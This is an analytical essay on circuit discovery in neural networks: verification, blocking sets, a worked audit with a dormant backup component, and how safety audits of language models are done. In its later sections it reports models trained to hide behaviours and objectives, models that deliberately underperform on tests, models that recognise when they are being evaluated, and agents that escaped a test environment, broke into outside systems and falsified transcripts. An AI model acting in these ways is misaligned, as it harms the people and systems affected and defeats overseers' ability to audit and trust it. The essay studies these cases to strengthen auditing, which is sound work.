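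If the condition is monotonic, a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returned $C$, but a smaller circuit $C'$ inside it also passes. Then some part is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tested removing that part, the remaining circuit still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity it passed. The search would therefore have deleted the part, which contradicts its presence in $C$.

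Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which agreement is monotonic:

1. The circuit must be input-robust over a region $Z$ while its outside components take any values that a region $Z'$ can produce.
2. $Z'$ must contain $Z$.
3. The values that components take on $Z'$ must be closed under concatenation. This means that if one takes some components' values from one input and the rest from another, a single input in $Z'$ must produce that mixture.

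Adding a component to the circuit switches the source of its value from the patching input to the circuit's own input. Under these conditions, the verifier already covered the resulting mixture when it checked the smaller circuit, so the worst disagreement cannot grow.

Redundancy violates the third condition. Two copies of a signal always have equal values, so no input gives one copy the value 0 and the other the value 1. Layers also conflict with the condition, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. The two can vary independently only if the later values are constant. Taken literally, the condition fails in almost any network with several layers, including the ones Hadad and colleagues tested, and they do not report checking it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so agreement may still be monotonic in those networks, though their theorem does not prove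 this.

Weaker guarantees don't require monotonicity. Repeating the greedy pass until no more parts can be removed always gives a locally minimal circuit, though the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of parts. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by testing the removal of half the parts, then a quarter more or fewer depending on the result, and so on. It would need about 15 tests for the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small.

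### Circuits and blocking sets

Every passing circuit contains at least one part from a blocking set, so removing the whole set leaves no circuit that passes. If the condition is monotonic, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full model breaks agreement.

In the earlier network $y=\max(a,b)$, either $a$ or $b$ alone is a circuit, but a set must contain both to block the behaviour. The smallest circuit therefore has one part and the smallest blocking set has two.

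An auditor who wants to remove a behaviour needs the smallest blocking set, whereas circuit discovery normally looks for the smallest circuit. The two can differ in more complicated ways as well. With $y=\max(a,\min(b,c))$, the output survives if $a$ works or if $b$ and $c$ both do:

| | Smallest possible sets |
|---|---|
| Circuits with no unnecessary part | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
| Blocking sets with no unnecessary part | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ |

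Each blocking set is a hitting set for the circuits, meaning that it shares at least one part with each of them. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for any monotonic condition, the smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest circuit, and the smallest set that hits every circuit is a smallest blocking set. Knowing all the circuits would therefore be enough to work out what to remove, but knowing only one is not.

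They use this duality to look for cardinally minimal circuits. Their algorithm removes each part alone, then each pair, and so on, and records which removals break agreement. It then calculates the smallest set containing at least one part from every recorded removal. If this set passes verification, no smaller circuit exists. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any circuit, provided the condition is monotonic.

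On a digit classifier with 34 neurons, the researchers tried the 6,579 possible sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, greedy search found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound. However, if four interchangeable parts could each produce the behaviour, a search limited to sets of up to three would find no blocking set.

Blocking agreement is also weaker than removing a behaviour. A circuit passes only if it stays close to the model throughout the region, so it fails if the two differ on a single input. The removed set then counts as blocking even if the behaviour persists on every other input. Removing parts can even increase the output, as when removing $b$ from $a-b+c$ doubles it. An audit would need to replace agreement with a condition such as "some input in the region still produces the behaviour". The duality carries over if that condition is monotonic, but cancelling parts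 can also make it non-monotonic.

### What verification found in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of greedy search, mostly on 100 batches of three images per network. One version deleted a part if the circuit's output stayed within the tolerance $\delta$ on the three images. The other deleted a part only if the verifier proved that the output stayed within $\delta$ across the whole region around those images. Both versions set the deleted parts to zero.

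| Network | Parts | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Size of verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
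| TaxiNet (steering a taxiing aircraft) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust by construction. Robustness required only one to three extra parts on average, so most of what the sampled search found was also in the verified circuit. The sampled search took less than half a second.

The share of sampled circuits that are robust depends considerably on the settings. On MNIST, 46% were robust when the region's radius was halved, and none were when it was five times the original. In that larger region, the verified circuits needed about 29 of the 34 neurons, so they left out little of the network. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

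For patching robustness, they compared verified circuits with ones found by ordinary zero or mean ablation. Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits were robust, depending on the network and the ablation. The verified circuits were similar in size and took between 3 and 90 minutes each to find. On CIFAR-10, though, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so few were left outside the circuit to patch. The robustness percentages exclude tests where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the patching tests on CIFAR-10 but at most 12% elsewhere.

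### How hard the search is in general

Even with a perfect verifier, someone still has to choose which circuits to check. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the difficulty of this choice grows with network size. One problem it covers is finding a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron that stays within a given size limit and gives the same output as the full network on a single given input.

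Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty, and many of the problems are also hard to approximate. Some belong to a class believed to be even harder. One example is deciding whether there is a circuit that agrees with the model on *every* input, where choosing the circuit and checking all the inputs are separate sources of difficulty.

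Two of their other problems bear directly on redundancy. One is to find the necessary neurons, those that belong to every minimal circuit for a behaviour. Neither of two interchangeable parts is necessary, because each is missing from the other's circuit. The other problem, which they call circuit robustness, is to find how many neurons can be removed, in any combination, without breaking the behaviour. For two interchangeable parts the answer is one, since the smallest blocking set contains both.

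These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but a trained network may be much easier than the worst case. The hitting-set problem is also NP-hard in general, yet Hadad and colleagues solved it with standard software. Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that are easy to solve, including the search for a quasi-minimal circuit. That search identifies one part that a particular circuit needs, but this does little to show what else in the model could replace that part.

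### Progress on transformers

Verification is the more immediate obstacle for language models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN placed first among this year's 13 verifiers. The dedicated transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, each with two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has about 1,600 times as many parameters. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation and allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.

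The difficulty of verification depends on architecture as well as size. Another benchmark in the competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small, though some of its tasks change only a single pixel. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes them through a softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method aimed at more precise results for transformers.

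The tools are improving in other ways. The competition's new file format allows one query to involve several networks, which should make it easier to compare a model with its circuit. Two researchers built the runner-up verifier in two months, with an AI system writing the code. But faster verifiers will not solve the problem that most points near an encoded word do not encode any word, whereas every point near an image is another image. A proof about the region around an encoded word would mostly cover inputs that the model never receives.

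A different kind of guarantee already works for GPT-2 small. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the prompts used to find it. They delete each prompt with probability $p$, run an ordinary discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, its place in the circuit then survives any

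$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, this covers a single change. Covering 59 changes at the same $\tau$ requires $p$ to be about 0.99, so each run sees only about one prompt in a hundred.

With EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified circuit for IOI reached full accuracy with 13% of the model's edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. The certified circuit is also more stable, but the method can still drop both of two interchangeable edges, as can keeping only the edges found in every run.

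### A proof of agreement is not a proof of mechanism

Like a good faithfulness score, verified agreement does not identify the components that the model actually uses. The earlier network with a dormant backup shows this if its input can take any value from 0 to 1:

$$p=x,\qquad b=x(1-p),\qquad y=p+b.$$

As before, $p$ produces the whole output at $x=1$. We can test each part for patching robustness at that input by letting the other part take any value that inputs between 0 and 1 can produce.

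- If the circuit is $b$ alone, $p$ takes some value $z$, and $b$ responds with $1-z$. The output is $z+(1-z)=1$, exactly as in the full network, for every $z$.
- If the circuit is $p$ alone, $b$ takes the value $z(1-z)$, which can be as large as 0.25. The output can therefore be off by 0.25.

With a tolerance of 0.2, the verifier would certify the idle backup $b$ and reject $p$, the part that normally produces the output. Greedy search would delete $p$ and keep $b$, whichever it tested first. The proof would be correct, since $b$ can produce the right output whatever $p$ does.

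A certified circuit also doesn't have to be the only one. In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible sets of parts always give the right answer, and five of these are subset-minimal. Two of the five, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$, have no part in common. A proof that $v_1$ agrees with the model on every input is as strong as such a guarantee can be, but $v_2$ and $v_4$ would still compute the same answer if $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$ were removed.

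## What circuit discovery can establish in a safety audit

An auditor who has found the circuit behind an unwanted behaviour usually wants to know what the model will do once somebody disables it. Even a proof that the circuit agrees with the model does not answer that. An audit report might make any of four claims:

1. These components suffice for the behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. Disabling them disables the behaviour.
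3. Nothing else in the model produces it.
4. The model lacks the behaviour.

Circuit discovery can give good evidence for claims 1 and 2 on the tested inputs. It can refute claim 3 by finding another route, but it cannot realistically establish it. It provides very little evidence about claim 4.

### An imagined audit

Suppose a coding assistant leaves out a permission check when a request names a particular customer. The auditor writes 500 requests naming this customer and 500 matching requests naming another firm. The metric is the margin, which is the logit of the unsafe line's first token minus that of the safe line's. The margin is +3 for the customer and −3 for the other firm. If the model always writes one of these two lines, it writes the unsafe one 95% of the time for the customer and 5% of the time for the other firm.

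Two components react to the customer's name, though the auditor does not know this yet. With $x=1$ if the request names the customer and $x=0$ otherwise,

$$p=x,\qquad b=0.8\,x(1-p),\qquad \text{margin}=-3+6\,(p+b).$$

This is the toy network with a dormant backup, except that the backup $b$ makes up for only 80% of the loss. The auditor runs ACDC, which again keeps the primary component $p$ and drops $b$, so the circuit runs from the name through $p$ to the output.

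| State of the model | Margin | Unsafe line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +3.0 | 95% |
| Everything outside the circuit ablated | +3.0 | 95% |
| Connection from $p$ to the output cut | −3.0 | 5% |
| Component $p$ disabled | +1.8 | 86% |
| Components $p$ and $b$ disabled | −3.0 | 5% |

The auditor has seen only the first three rows, where the circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly and cutting it restores normal behaviour. The developer therefore edits the weights so that $p$ always outputs zero, and releases the model. The released model still writes the unsafe line 86% of the time.

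The problem arose because the auditor cut a connection, which left $b$ inactive, while the developer disabled a component, which activated $b$. Running the same 500 requests on the edited model would have revealed this in minutes. A completeness test would also have revealed it, since removing $p$ leaves the circuit at −3 and the full model at +1.8.

There are two ways to fix the failed repair. The developer can copy the auditor's test, leaving $p$ in place and subtracting its output from the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. This works on the tested requests, but it is a strange fix because it depends on the faulty component continuing to suppress its backup. Or the auditor can search again with $p$ disabled, as CoAx does, find $b$, and have the developer disable both.

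### Sufficiency and removal

Claim 1 holds up well in this audit, provided that the values inserted outside the circuit neither carry the behaviour themselves nor activate a normally idle part of the circuit. Redundancy makes the claim less informative but not false, because the idle backup $b$ alone, treated as a circuit, would also produce the unsafe line 86% of the time.

Good evidence for the claim would be a result for each prompt, not just an average, under several kinds of ablation. For very small networks, a verifier can extend the claim to a whole region of inputs. To make the stronger claim that the model uses $p$, the auditor also needs a test in which everything else runs normally, such as the cut in the third row of the table.

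Claim 2 predicts the effect of one intervention, so the auditor can test it by carrying out that intervention. The auditor has to assume that the developer will make the same intervention and that the model will receive inputs similar to those tested. A backup can make the claim false, as it did here.

Redundancy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Removing a whole circuit may disable the behavior because it also removes something the backup depends on. But a developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities will prefer to remove less, and a smaller removal may leave the backup working.

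The behaviour can also disappear because the removal broke the model. The auditor therefore needs to report how well the edited model does on unrelated tasks, and what happens after removing random sets of components of the same size.

### Other routes and absence

Suppose a third component, $c$, responds to the customer's web address instead of the name. None of the 1,000 requests contains a web address, so $c$ was inactive in every run, including those with $p$ and $b$ disabled. The auditor can truthfully report that disabling $p$ and $b$ stops the behaviour on the tested requests, but would be wrong to claim that nothing else produces it.

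Claim 3 assumes that at least one combination of input and removal the auditor tried would have revealed any other route. Each additional backup makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because the auditor has to disable all the other routes at once before the last one makes a difference. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but a search that finds none rules out only the routes it could have found.

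The best evidence that a repair worked, short of a proof, would come from trying to bring the behaviour back. People who had no part in the repair could write new prompts for the edited model, and the auditor could repeat the circuit search on any prompt that triggers the behaviour. A proof would have to show that the disabled components form a blocking set, which researchers can do only for small networks and limited regions of inputs.

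Circuit discovery mostly cannot establish Claim 4, because without at least one prompt on which the behaviour occurs, the auditor has no effect to trace. Even if the components that produced the behaviour in an earlier version of the model are inactive in the new one, the auditor cannot conclude that the behaviour is gone, because redundant components may now produce it.

The usual evidence for absence is a large number of tests in which the behaviour does not occur. It assumes that the tests would have triggered the behaviour if the model had it. If the behaviour occurs on a share $q$ of requests, the probability of missing it in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the tests leave plausible:

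$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if 30,000 tests produce no incident, the behaviour could still occur on one request in 10,000, which is 100 times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. Rare triggers are even harder to rule out by testing. If only one request in a million names the customer, there is a 97% chance that none of 30,000 randomly chosen requests will.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evidence for claim 4 therefore has to include deliberate attempts to trigger the behaviour, a look at the training data and a check on whether the model can distinguish tests from real use. Together these support an estimate of how likely the behaviour is, which is a weaker conclusion than claim 4.

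### What auditors use in practice

Published audits of large models rely mainly on tools other than circuit discovery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of these tools. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

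| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that fixes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the 13 sets included circuit discovery, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would have helped. Five sets gave the agent access to the model's internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more strongly against confession.

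Internal tools were more useful in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs when it could also see the model's sparse features, some of which concerned AI governance and prompted it to ask about policy. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops in ordinary training.

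In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it and to hide this objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another game, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returns to the model with the hidden objective. Its tool trains one language model to describe an internal activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with the alternatives, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

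The same tool helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The descriptions can also be wrong, for instance by naming a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat them as hypotheses and check them by steering the model, inspecting training data or drawing attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output. None of these checks is an automated search by ablation, though attribution graphs are the most similar to circuits. Anthropic says that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of such graphs carefully.

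In one steering test, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the internal state at the end of the first line to favour "mouse", but this worked only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more in another layer. If so, changing it in one place would often fail for the same reason that ablating one of two duplicate components does.

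Internal evidence can also help auditors judge the tests themselves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, internal evidence linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust a test in which nothing bad happened.

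Circuit discovery requires access to the model, which investigators sometimes lack. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluator METR investigated but could not run the main model involved, so it could not use circuit discovery. It worked instead from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

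Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete mechanistic accounts of models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly tried to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

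One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it has happened, which often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A partial account of the model may be enough to show this, whereas claim 3 requires an account of everything else the model could do.

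### Useful leads and claims of absence

The argument for using incomplete circuits is that investigators rarely need complete ones. If changing a component changes the output, the component matters, even if other components could do the same job. Each such finding suggests something to check by other means, such as which prompts should trigger the behaviour or which training data to inspect. A wrong lead wastes some time but then fails the check. When a lead points to bad training data, as the Russian answers did, the developer can correct the data without identifying every component it affected.

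An incomplete circuit may even be enough to control a behaviour. In the imagined audit, the developer could leave $p$ alone and raise an alarm whenever it becomes active. The alarm would catch every request that names the customer, because the backup stays silent as long as $p$ works. Disabling $p$ would wake the backup and switch off the alarm at the same time. (The alarm would still miss requests that contain only the web address.)

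A claim of absence covers every input and every combination of components, so a single exception makes it false. Nobody can check all the inputs or all the combinations for a large model, and combining several imperfect methods does not solve this if they share a weakness. Suppose two tests each miss a fault 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, but if both fail exactly when the model recognises a test, both miss it 10% of the time. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A neat circuit diagram adds to this danger because people may take it as a sign that the search is complete.

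This second argument rules out stating claims 3 and 4 as facts about a large model, but circuits can still serve as leads, and the claims can still be stated as estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this kind of estimate for absence. It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, where misalignment roughly means behaviour at odds with what the developers intend. It bases this on four arguments, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

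Whether these four arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Any that relies on tests would be weaker if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the report lists among its limitations. Such estimates can change with the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

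### A proposal to disclose assumptions

In the position paper of May 2026 that lists the unstated assumptions behind patching, Lin and Liu also propose a rule for publishing causal claims about neural networks. They borrow it from econometrics, where authors are expected to say which assumptions let them conclude that one thing causes another. The practice has not ended disputes there, but it gives critics something definite to dispute. A paper would have to:

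1. say in its abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. provide, for each core assumption, a test that could show it to be false, an analysis of what follows if it is, or a statement of what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if important assumptions failed.

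Lin and Liu think Wang and colleagues should state that the IOI circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The backup name movers contradict the second assumption. Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways, which is unfair because another group raised that concern a year later.

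Their evidence that the rule is needed is uneven. Of the ten papers they examined, five used a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this. Three more did so with caveats. In a further sample of 30 papers, two coders found the same practice in 19 to 26, depending on how strictly their disagreements are resolved.

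Lin and Liu emphasize that none of the 30 papers had a section on its assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract is very unlikely to contain such a section. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was also only slightly above chance. Lin and Liu rightly say that the proposal does not depend on these counts.

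Lin and Liu discuss three objections to the disclosure rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They answer that authors can avoid the rule by not making causal claims. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they answer that the rule does not impose any particular causal framework. The third and most serious is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Their reply that reviewers should learn to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones is optimistic.

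The fourth requirement is a better safeguard, provided that authors choose to test whether disabling $p$ activates another component, since anyone can simply write that it does not. The auditor in the imagined case would have had to disable $p$ to run that test, and would have discovered the backup before the developer released the model.

Kadu and colleagues cite the proposal with approval and offer a checklist for patching experiments. They recommend that researchers decide which explanations to consider before using the results to choose among them, record the internal states that their interventions reach, and call a comparison unresolved if numerical noise could account for the difference. Kadu and colleagues also report that two of their own hypotheses failed the criteria they had registered in advance.

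### What an audit report should disclose

A safety audit needs fuller disclosure than a research paper, because somebody may release a model on the strength of it. If the audit relies on a circuit, its report should include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the auditor could run it, change its internal values and see its training data;
- the prompts, the metric and the values inserted during ablation, with the spread of results across prompts as well as the average;
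- the search method, its threshold, and how much the circuits from repeated searches overlapped;
- every removal the auditor tried, alone or in combination, including those that failed, and the effect of removing random components;
- the change that the developer actually made, and how often the behaviour occurred afterwards on both old and new prompts;
- each assumption behind a causal claim, with the result of a test that could have shown it to be false;
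- for any statement about absence, the number and source of the tests, the highest rate of the behaviour that they leave plausible, and any evidence that the model recognised them.

In the imagined audit, the auditor would report the rate of unsafe lines for the intact model, the model with $p$ disabled, and the model with both $p$ and $b$ disabled. The auditor would also state that the search for a third component used only the original requests, and would include those 1,000 requests so that another auditor could notice that none contains the customer's web address.
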